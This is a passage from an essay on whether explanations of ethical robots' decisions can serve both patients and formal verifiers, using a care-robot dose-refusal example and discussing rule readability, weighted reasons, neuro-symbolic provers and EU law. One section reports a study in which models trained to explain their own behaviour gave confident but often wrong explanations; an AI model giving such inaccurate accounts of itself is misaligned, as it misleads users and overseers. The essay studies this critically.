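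The comparison doesn't support such a strong claim, because "they grow inside their mothers" is true and no longer than the false answer, "you buy them at the store". Leaving something out makes an explanation false only if the explanation denies or misdescribes what is missing. For example, an explanation that lists three features out of a million is accurate if it presents them as the three with the most weight, but false if it presents them as the only ones.

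The care robot's explanation was true, but the patient drew a false conclusion from it. Compare two general statements that the robot could make, neither of which mentions 5%:

- "I tell the nurse about a refusal only if I think missing the dose could harm you."
- "I tell the nurse about a refusal whenever I think missing the dose could harm you."

The first follows from the robot's specification, because a risk of 5% or more is a risk. The second is false, as the tablet at 4.9% shows. A simplification can therefore be proved if it claims no more than the specification guarantees. This weakens the argument's third step, because the accepted text may differ from the proved text but still follow from it, in which case the proof covers both.

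The robot's actual explanation uses "because", so the patient has to guess which general statement holds, and many patients would probably assume both do. Someone therefore still has to check what listeners conclude from the explanation, as well as whether it is true.

How deep this conflict goes depends on the machine. If the robot has written rules, its designers can work out which short statements follow from them. A large learned model has no complete, readable text to derive such statements from. Engineers can explain a simpler approximation of the model instead, but Dyoub and colleagues warn that this trades fidelity for simplicity. For these systems, Charisi and colleagues' pessimism is closer to the truth, although a modest statement that engineers have tested thoroughly can still be honest.

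### Rules that people can read and computers can check

Perhaps one text could serve both the patient and the verifier. Dyoub and colleagues consider logical rules easy for people to understand. Michael Fisher, who with Dennis developed much of the work on verifying ethical machines, takes a similar view in Muehlhauser's 2014 interview, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*. He thinks high-level rules "remain relatively transparent even as their numbers increase", while methods of proof scale less well. His group therefore tries to limit the size of the part of the machine that makes the important decisions. He hopes that logic can condense 100,000 rules into 1,000 or even 100.

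If Fisher is right, a growing rulebook becomes impossible to verify before it becomes impossible to read, and the argument is wrong to describe specifications for this kind of machine as precise but unreadable. His examples also suggest that precision can make proof harder. One is the property that, when someone makes a request to a robot, there is at least an 80% probability that the robot will believe the request was made and then intend to reply within 30 seconds. At the time, researchers could verify either an agent's beliefs and intentions or its probabilities, but were still working on combining the two.

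Siu and colleagues tested how well people understand formal specifications. They gave 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. Each specification limited the plans that the blue team could make. Participants had to decide whether every permitted plan would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan could meet the specification. They saw the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

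People were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would be expected to score about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid, and when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Participants tended to prefer the English text, but showed no sign of being more accurate with it.

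These specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and a hospital's policy could easily be longer. On the other hand, the task was new to everyone, and the researchers don't treat the score as an estimate of how well people would check real robots. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method, but the title of their paper, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, suggests that the task remained difficult.

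Fisher could still be right that people can read each rule. To check a specification, they must also work out everything that the rules jointly permit, which is what a model checker does. A patient who asks about one refusal needs only the rule that applied. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed a study by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers judged whether a single run obeyed a formula. These participants did better, though they had training in logic and only two answers to choose from. A readable rule may therefore both explain one decision and serve as a specification for proof, but its readability is poor evidence that an inspector who approves it has worked out its consequences.

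Until recently, few researchers seem to have looked for such evidence. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called specifications in temporal logic interpretable or made similar claims. None of them tested whether people other than the authors could interpret the specifications.

### Strict rules or weighted reasons

Designers may have to give up some provable guarantees to get a robot that can always give a reason for its actions. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hypothetical hospital robot that serves three patients and must sometimes recharge its battery. Patients' requests range from fetching water to resuscitation. Patients can't state how urgent a request is, because they might always choose the highest level, so the robot learns the urgency only when it reaches them.

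The robot has rules. It must answer an urgent request, and it must recharge if the request is minor and answering would leave it without enough power to return to the charger. Because it doesn't know which rule applies, it treats each possibility as a reason and calculates the reason's strength:

strength = probability of the situation × importance of the principle

The system adds up the reasons for each option, adds a score for how well the option serves the system's ordinary goals, and picks the option with the highest total.

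Suppose answering urgent requests has an importance of 10 and recharging an importance of 1, and both options serve the robot's ordinary goals equally well. If a request has a 5% chance of being urgent, the case for answering it has a strength of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the case for recharging 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the robot recharges. It can explain that the request was probably minor and that answering would have left it without power, but the patient may have needed resuscitation.

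Baum and colleagues accept this consequence. Nobody could verify that their robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is the smallest hope, but they say its behaviour would always be justifiable. They think this is the right compromise for many settings, though not for autonomous weapons or trading systems, where people demand firmer guarantees. In those cases, strict principles should override everything else, even if the system sometimes cannot act at all.

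The trade-off is limited, because weights still allow some proofs. With the numbers above, the robot answers whenever 10p > 1 − p, where p is the probability that a request is urgent. A verifier could prove that the robot answers whenever p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. The hospital would then have a guarantee that applies above that threshold, rather than one that always applies. An everyday explanation would leave out this threshold too.

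With more principles, the threshold would shift whenever a weight changed. The outcome can also depend on how a robot combines the scores, which few patients would think to ask about. Baum and colleagues compare an option that scores 18 for moral reasons and 3 for usefulness with one that scores 10 for each. Their robot adds the scores and picks the first option, 21 to 20. If it multiplied them, it would pick the second, 100 to 54.

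Dennis and Fisher would object that weights are worse for explanation as well as for proof, because they think systems that balance several objectives by numerical optimisation are harder to scrutinise and to verify. On their view, written rules are better for both the patient and the verifier, so the choice of method creates no conflict between them. Baum and colleagues reply, in effect, that people also make decisions by weighing reasons, so they should easily grasp the explanations of a robot that does the same. They have not tested this, and they leave turning the robot's network of arguments into useful explanations to later research.

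### Explanations tuned for approval

Even if designers could settle all these technical questions, a manufacturer would still have a motive to write the explanation separately from the specification. Suppose it tests two explanations on patients: "Missing the dose could harm you" and "I estimated a 6% risk, and I report anything from 5% up." If patients rate the first more highly, the manufacturer will probably keep it, although only the second would help them predict that the system won't report a 4.9% risk. The proof doesn't depend on the explanation's wording, so a verifier wouldn't notice the change.

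In the capture-the-flag experiment, people preferred the English text but did not become detectably more accurate, which shows on a small scale that people can approve of an explanation without understanding more. Language models offer a more worrying example. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied models trained to explain their own unusual behaviour and mistakes. It asked five other models, from a fairly small one to Claude Opus 4.8, to predict what the trained models would do if parts of the input changed. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The explanations confidently named specific changes that would supposedly alter the behaviour, but they were often wrong.

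That experiment measured prediction, not whether people liked the explanations, so it does not show what training for approval would do. But a patient might rate confident, specific explanations highly. Mayne and colleagues' more favourable results also show that explanations from language models need not mislead. Whether they do seems to depend on the models, the training and the behaviour in question.

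This conflict arises from commercial incentives rather than logic, and in practice it may be the hardest to remove. A manufacturer needs only some care to define "harm" or state a threshold, but it has a reason not to if a more pleasant explanation without those details earns more money. A hospital could reduce the conflict by paying for explanations that help patients predict more accurately what the system will do.

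### Whether a proof needs an explanation

If the software behind the "Why did you do that?" button only reads the robot's records and cannot affect its decisions, adding it leaves every existing proof intact. The argument therefore does not show that explanation undermines verification. But patients act on what they hear. A patient who gets a misleading explanation might hide unwanted tablets from the robot, and a proof about how the robot responds to refusals does not cover refusals it fails to detect.

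Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2018) argue in *From Machine Ethics to Machine Explainability and Back* that moral behaviour, even when verified, is not enough to justify trust in a machine. They say the machine must also be able to explain its decisions by referring to its actual ethical reasoning. In their later paper, they argue that this is necessary because machines act on incomplete information. For example, a robot that doesn't know how urgent a request is will sometimes do what turns out to be wrong. Dyoub and colleagues agree that verified ethical behaviour needs supporting explanation. Alaieri and Vellino add that people need to know which ethical principles a robot applies and that it applies them predictably.

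The best support for this view comes from factual mistakes. A proof would not reveal that the patient had taken the tablet an hour earlier. If the robot explained, "I had no record that you had taken this tablet," the patient could correct it at once. Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, lists this kind of benefit among several. Explanations can help developers locate faults, help people decide who is responsible, and let people keep control of a situation.

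The claim about trust is less well supported. A patient could reasonably trust a robot because a regulator has examined its proofs, without hearing any explanation, just as people trust paracetamol in Babic and colleagues' example. But the regulator would have to know what the proofs leave out, including where the 5% threshold came from and how accurate the estimates are. The patient would also need to know what the approval covers, because a certificate that the robot correctly reports risks of 5% or more is of little use to someone who relies on it to report every risk.

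The papers that make this claim rely mainly on argument rather than experiments with patients. *Care Robot Transparency Isn't Enough for Trust* (2018) mentions a study in which participants expected a care robot's ethical decisions to be transparent before they would trust it. This supports the view that people want explanations, but as the title suggests, explanations may not be all they want.

Baum and colleagues require explanations to refer to the machine's actual reasoning. This would rule out an invented reason, but not the care robot's misleading one. When the robot said that missing the dose could harm the patient, it was referring to the record that had led it to tell the nurse, but the patient still didn't know what had to happen for that record to be created. Someone therefore has to compare what people understand from the explanation with what the specification requires.

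Asking people to judge examples may work better than asking them to read formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes software that finds a formula for someone who knows what a robot should do but can't write it in logic. In its example, a delivery robot's user accepts a run in which the robot picks something up and then delivers it, and rejects one in which it does both at the same moment. Each answer eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, and the user can also answer questions in ordinary language. The demonstration used a simulated user, so it doesn't show how reliably real people would answer.

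The hospital could use the same idea in reverse, by telling patients why the robot reported the tablet at 6% and then asking what the robot would do about tablets at 5% and 4.9%. If most patients expected it to report both, the hospital would know that its explanation had led them to expect more than the verifiers had proved. It could then reword the explanation or change the threshold. Choosing a new threshold would be a medical and moral decision, which neither the patients' predictions nor the proof could settle.

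## Designs and rules that try to serve both users and verifiers

Some researchers have tried to design machines that draw their explanations from the same rules or proofs that satisfy an inspector. Standards bodies and lawmakers have mostly specified what each audience should receive.

### Rules in one component, facts in others

Dennis and Fisher propose an ethical arbiter, a program that uses written rules to compare a machine's options. It gets its facts from several evidential reasoners, each covering one ethical feature, so a care robot might have one for harm and another for privacy. They want the arbiter to be declarative, meaning that programmers write the logic of a decision rather than the order of the calculations, because they expect such rules to be easier to read and verify.

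The reasoners can use different methods. Simulation, for example, can predict collisions, but Dennis and Fisher doubt it could establish a risk to someone's autonomy or track how private information spreads within a family. Most existing systems avoid this problem by using very simple reasoners or receiving the facts in advance. The weapons governor's designers assumed it could identify targets accurately.

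A proof about the arbiter does not help the patient who took the tablet an hour earlier, because that patient's complaint is about a reasoner. Dennis and Fisher also suggest that a machine may need to gather information before it intervenes, which might help. Their example is a home-support robot that checks whether a smoker knows the risks and then leaves them to smoke. A care robot could likewise ask, "Have you already taken this today?" The architecture divides the practical problems they list among components but, they say, solves none of them.

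An explanation drawn from written rules can also state which rule the decision broke. In an example from Drechsler and Plump, an attacker asks where someone is. Their program selects a lie because protecting life outranks truthfulness, but it still records the lie as a violation. A care robot built this way could say, "I told the nurse because preventing serious harm outranks privacy, but I did breach your privacy." Both parts of this explanation come from the comparison that a verifier would check.

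### Justifying an opaque decision

A large neural network has no written rules that could be quoted to explain its decisions. *Reasonable Machines* (Benzmüller and Lomfeld, 2020) proposes leaving such a system opaque and adding a separate program, a governor, that reasons with explicit symbols. When the opaque system proposes an action, the governor searches for a justification in ethical and legal rules that regulators have written in logic. Any justification it finds becomes the basis of the explanation for users.

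Benzmüller and Lomfeld compare this with Haidt's account, in which people judge by intuition and find reasons afterwards. They argue that society can ignore what first motivated someone if the person's conduct and stated reasons comply with shared standards. They conclude that machines don't need to be transparent either, as long as they produce acceptable reasons after the fact.

If the governor worked, a verifier could be sure that every action it approved had a justification under the official rules. This design comes close to implementing Babic and colleagues' position, and it has the same weakness. The governor would approve every report from the robot that reports dangerous refusals only when the patient belongs to one ethnic group. It could detect the robot's failure to report other patients' refusals only if its designers made it check decisions to do nothing.

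The governor also needs a way to settle conflicts between reasons. Benzmüller and Lomfeld want it to accept reasons from several ethical traditions, but rules that recognise both safety and confidentiality could equally justify telling the nurse or keeping quiet. Unless regulators also decide which reason takes priority, the governor might approve whatever the opaque system proposed.

As an alternative, they suggest a second neural network that writes the reasons. They accept that it would also be opaque, but think this matters less if its reasons consistently meet the standards. A verifier would then have no rules to examine. The paper sets out a research programme, and nobody yet knows how often a governor would find a justification for a bad decision.

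### Counterexamples as explanations

A model checker already produces something like an explanation when a proof fails, because it prints the run that broke the property. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) uses these counterexamples in a model of people and drones searching a disaster area. In one dilemma, a failing drone can crash into a public car park or into a hangar that holds the team's equipment. It may choose the hangar only if a commander agrees. When the commander in the model refused, the property requiring authorisation failed, and the checker drew the run as a graph that an engineer could follow to see why the hangar was ruled out.

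The engineer can also step through a simulation that lists the permitted actions, the forbidden ones, the reasons for forbidding them and the ethical principle applied. A patient would want much the same information, but here it is recorded in the states of a formal model. The paper acknowledges that answers to "why" questions in ordinary language would serve end users better, and it leaves tests with users to later work. For now, the engineer who uses the tool also judges by eye whether it resolved the dilemma correctly.

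With 11 agents and 31 properties, the checker handled a model with about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states in under ten seconds, whereas Bremner and colleagues needed days for a robot with three tasks. But the drone researchers checked a design, not the program that the drones would run. They also gave every outcome a number for how good or bad it was, and the proof assumes that these numbers are right. For example, they rated waiting too long for lost communications as worse than the drone crashing and damaging only itself.

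Counterexamples also suit engineers better than patients because they show how a system can violate a property, while a patient may be asking about a decision that violated none.

### A language model drafts and a prover checks

Language models write readable explanations but can't guarantee their logic, while theorem provers can check logic but don't read English. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, combine the two in a system called Logic-Explainer. It explains why an act is wrong by identifying the moral norm that the act violates. One of their examples is the statement "I left from the prison without checking out", which the system handles as follows:

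1. The language model, GPT-3.5, drafts an explanation and guesses which norm the act violates. It guesses respect for authority, because a prison is an institution of authority and checking out keeps people safe.
2. The model translates its draft into Prolog, a programming language based on logic.
3. A solver takes each norm on a fixed list and works backwards, looking for sentences that would prove a violation. It finds no proof, because nothing in the draft connects leaving with disobedience.
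4. The model looks for missing premises and writes a new draft of seven sentences. One of them states that leaving without permission can be a form of disobedience, and the solver now finds a proof.
5. The system drops the sentences that the proof did not need, which leaves three.

The same group later replaced the solver with Isabelle, a stricter theorem prover, and moved from ethics to general reasoning. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, Explanation-Refiner. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, Faithful-Refiner. The table gives the share of explanations that passed the logical check before and after repair.

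| System and language model | Material | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-Explainer, GPT-3.5 | Easier moral statements | 40.4% | 65.1% |
| Logic-Explainer, GPT-3.5 | Harder moral statements | 31.7% | 55.2% |
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | Everyday scenes | 36% | 84% |
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | Science questions, usually two facts | 12% | 55% |
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | Science questions, up to 16 facts | 2% | 37% |
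| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | Everyday scenes | 41% | 95% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | Science questions, usually two facts | 17% | 90% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | Science questions, up to 16 facts | 7% | 73% |

These are large gains over step-by-step reasoning alone, with which only 22.9% of GPT-3.5's explanations passed for the easier moral statements and 10.3% for the harder ones.

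However, a moral explanation passed if the solver reached the same norm that the model had guessed, even if that guess was wrong. Quan and colleagues also compared the guesses with human annotators' labels and scored their accuracy out of 100. Over three rounds of repair, the score rose only from 52.8 to 57.6 on the easier statements and from 58.3 to 58.6 on the harder ones. People scored 85.1 and 83.4. The repairs therefore improved the logic of the explanations much more than the moral judgement behind them.

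Logic-Explainer's proofs are also less strict than ordinary logical proofs, because its solver can treat two words as equivalent if a computer model rates their meanings as similar enough. In a case about crushing a frog, the proof had to establish physical harm. "Pushing force" was rated closer to "physical harm" (0.823) than "crush" was (0.672), and the solver built its proof on the link between "pushing force" and "physical harm". The conclusion is sensible, but a regulator might not accept a safety proof that relied on such a step.

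Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, bring the newer method back to ethics, using a framework for legal and ethical logics that Benzmüller helped to develop. They wrote or adapted 103 cases, 47 of them typical of medical ethics. In one, a patient who is severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The explanation argues that the doctor should treat, because a refusal made without mental competence isn't an autonomous choice. The prover found gaps in this argument, and GPT-4o filled them differently depending on the logic it was using:

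- **A general-purpose logic:** the model added an exception, so that a refusal is normally a reason not to treat unless the patient lacks mental competence.
- **A logic designed for obligations:** the model added that, when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to promote wellbeing through life-saving treatment "takes precedence".

Someone could accept the exception but dispute the claim about precedence, since a confused patient may have refused the same treatment when well. The engineers' choice of logic therefore changed the moral reason a user would read. The best combination of model and logic produced valid explanations in 77.67% of cases, and it used a logic in which anything obligatory is also permitted.

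In this test, the researchers supplied the verdict and the model searched for premises to support it. If they had supplied the verdict "The robot should have kept quiet", the model might well have found premises for that too. A valid proof also doesn't make an explanation faithful, since a prover could accept the explanation about seizures given by the robot that was really following the note about the nurse.

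### A valid proof of the wrong sentence

The prover checks only the translation, so everything depends on whether the language model translated correctly. Suppose the care robot offers this explanation: "Missing a dose is sometimes dangerous. The patient missed a dose tonight. I should report anything dangerous. So I should report tonight's missed dose." If d stands for any dose, ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∀ means "for every", the first sentence could become either of these formulas:

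- **Correct:** ∃d (missed(d) ∧ dangerous(d))
- **Incorrect:** ∀d (missed(d) → dangerous(d))

Under the incorrect formula, every missed dose is dangerous. Tonight's dose was missed, so it is dangerous, and the robot should therefore report it. Each step is valid, so the prover accepts the argument. The conclusion can't be proved under the correct formula, because another dose might have been the dangerous one. The original explanation is a bad argument, and the prover accepted a different argument. A proof about translated sentences applies to the originals only if the translation preserves their meaning.

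Such errors are common enough to matter. Quan and colleagues had people check samples of the translations for mistakes with words like "all" and "some", which the prover cannot detect. Faithful-Refiner normally asks the language model to look for these mistakes before the proof begins. When the researchers removed that step for DeepSeek-V3, the mistakes became more frequent by 6, 10 and 7 percentage points on the three kinds of material, reaching 38% on the hardest. The final pass rates changed by only +1, +3 and −3 points, so judging by them alone would have made the step seem unnecessary.

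The repair process may even favour some mistakes, because the system tries again when a mistranslation makes a proof fail but keeps one that makes it succeed. Translating "some" as "all" usually makes a premise stronger and a proof easier, so errors of this kind are particularly likely to survive.

A correct translation can still contain a false premise. In one set of science questions, human reviewers found factual errors in 1.82% of the explanations that GPT-4 had repaired. Quan and colleagues give the example "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is untrue of snakes.

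One remedy is to translate the formulas back into English and show them to the person whose reasoning they represent. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) does this for students writing mathematical proofs. It splits each proof into small steps, translates each step into the formal language Lean, and checks it. Students can click on a step to see how the system interpreted it and whether it passed. Guo and colleagues argue that users can trust the result only after confirming that the system checked the reasoning they intended. They also designed it not to repair flawed arguments silently, because students would then not learn that their own version had failed.

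A hospital ethicist who saw "every missed dose is dangerous" would spot the mistake without knowing formal logic. The method can fail because a language model also writes the translation back into English and could restore the word "sometimes" by accident. The models in the experiments by Quan and colleagues are old, and current ones probably make fewer errors, but a prover still can't detect the errors that remain.

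### Whether proofs reassure people

Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right*, distinguish "hard" assurances, which help a system gain certification, from "soft" ones, which are meant to influence users' trust. They note that users often can't relate to hard assurances. A mathematical proof is about as hard as an assurance can be, so it might have little effect on a patient's trust.

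The most direct experiment supports that doubt. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group had an automated adviser with no further information, a second had one that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, a third had one with a mathematical proof that it took their investment preferences into account, and a fourth had a certified human adviser. The type of assurance had almost no effect on trust or on how dependable people thought the adviser was, although the researchers had expected trust to rise from the first group to the third. The type of assurance did affect how well people felt they understood the adviser.

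The paper's title raises the question of whether verification might still affect behaviour, because the median participant invested 30% more with the verified adviser. This is weak evidence because the difference is only descriptive. The abstract also gives the medians as €65,000 and €50,000, although participants had just €10,000 to invest, so at least one of these figures is wrong. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed affected trust much more than verification did. Similarly, a patient might judge the care robot by whether its last report to the nurse turned out to be necessary, regardless of what its makers had proved.

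People do say that such assurances matter. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important when choosing one. They also cite a study in which people rated an AI seal for formal verification as more important than seals for transparency or training data, yet certification labels had no effect on trust. This may be because technical measurements overwhelm or bore end users, a worry some interviewees raised in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of labels for AI systems.

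Professionals seem easier to convince. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), carried out at the engineering company Bosch, about 37% of participants thought formal verification very probably makes systems safer, and 34% thought it definitely does. Participants were judging the method in general rather than their trust in a particular machine.

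Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on an ethical decision. Researchers could easily do so with the refused dose, by telling some participants that a proof shows the robot never reports a refusal unless it believes there is danger. They should also ask participants what they think the proof covers. Anyone who mistakenly thought it showed that the robot is never wrong about danger would trust the robot more because of that mistake.

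### What standards and laws require

In 2021, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers approved IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. It has separate scales, each from 0 to 5, for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. On the scale for users, a manual is enough for level 1. At level 3, users must be able to ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Certifiers need evidence about how the designers built and checked the system.

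A care robot could therefore score well with patients and badly with certifiers, or the reverse. The standard is practical because a manufacturer can improve one score at a time. But two good scores would not establish that the "why" button and the certifiers' documents describe the same behaviour. For the tablet with a 4.9% risk, the level 4 question would help the patient more than the level 3 question, because the answer would reveal that the robot plans to stay silent.

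The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also requires different documents for different audiences. Makers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for the organisations that use the systems. Article 86 gives some of the people affected by a decision a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

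The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation. A hospital would have to explain a robot that another company designed and verified, and it could easily write something that patients accept but the proof does not support. Our patient might not have a right to an explanation, because Article 86 covers only systems on a particular list in the Act, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

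Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those on this list. Anyone who wants to rely on the article should check the current timetable.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice came closer to connecting the two texts in case C-203/22, decided under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know how the check worked. The regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, and the court had to decide what that means.

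The court ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The company must instead explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result.

For the care robot, an explanation of that kind would be "I estimated a 6% risk, and below 5% I would not have told the nurse." The ruling applies only to certain decisions that machines make without meaningful human involvement, so it may not cover a robot that passes information to a nurse. It is still the best of the three as a model for explanations, because a verifier can use the specification to check a claim about what would have changed the result.

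The court also ruled that companies that want to keep their methods secret must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. That body would have both the full method and the explanation given to the customer, and could check whether they agree. Under the ruling, however, its task is to weigh secrecy against the customer's right of access, so a misleading explanation could still go unnoticed if nobody compared the two.
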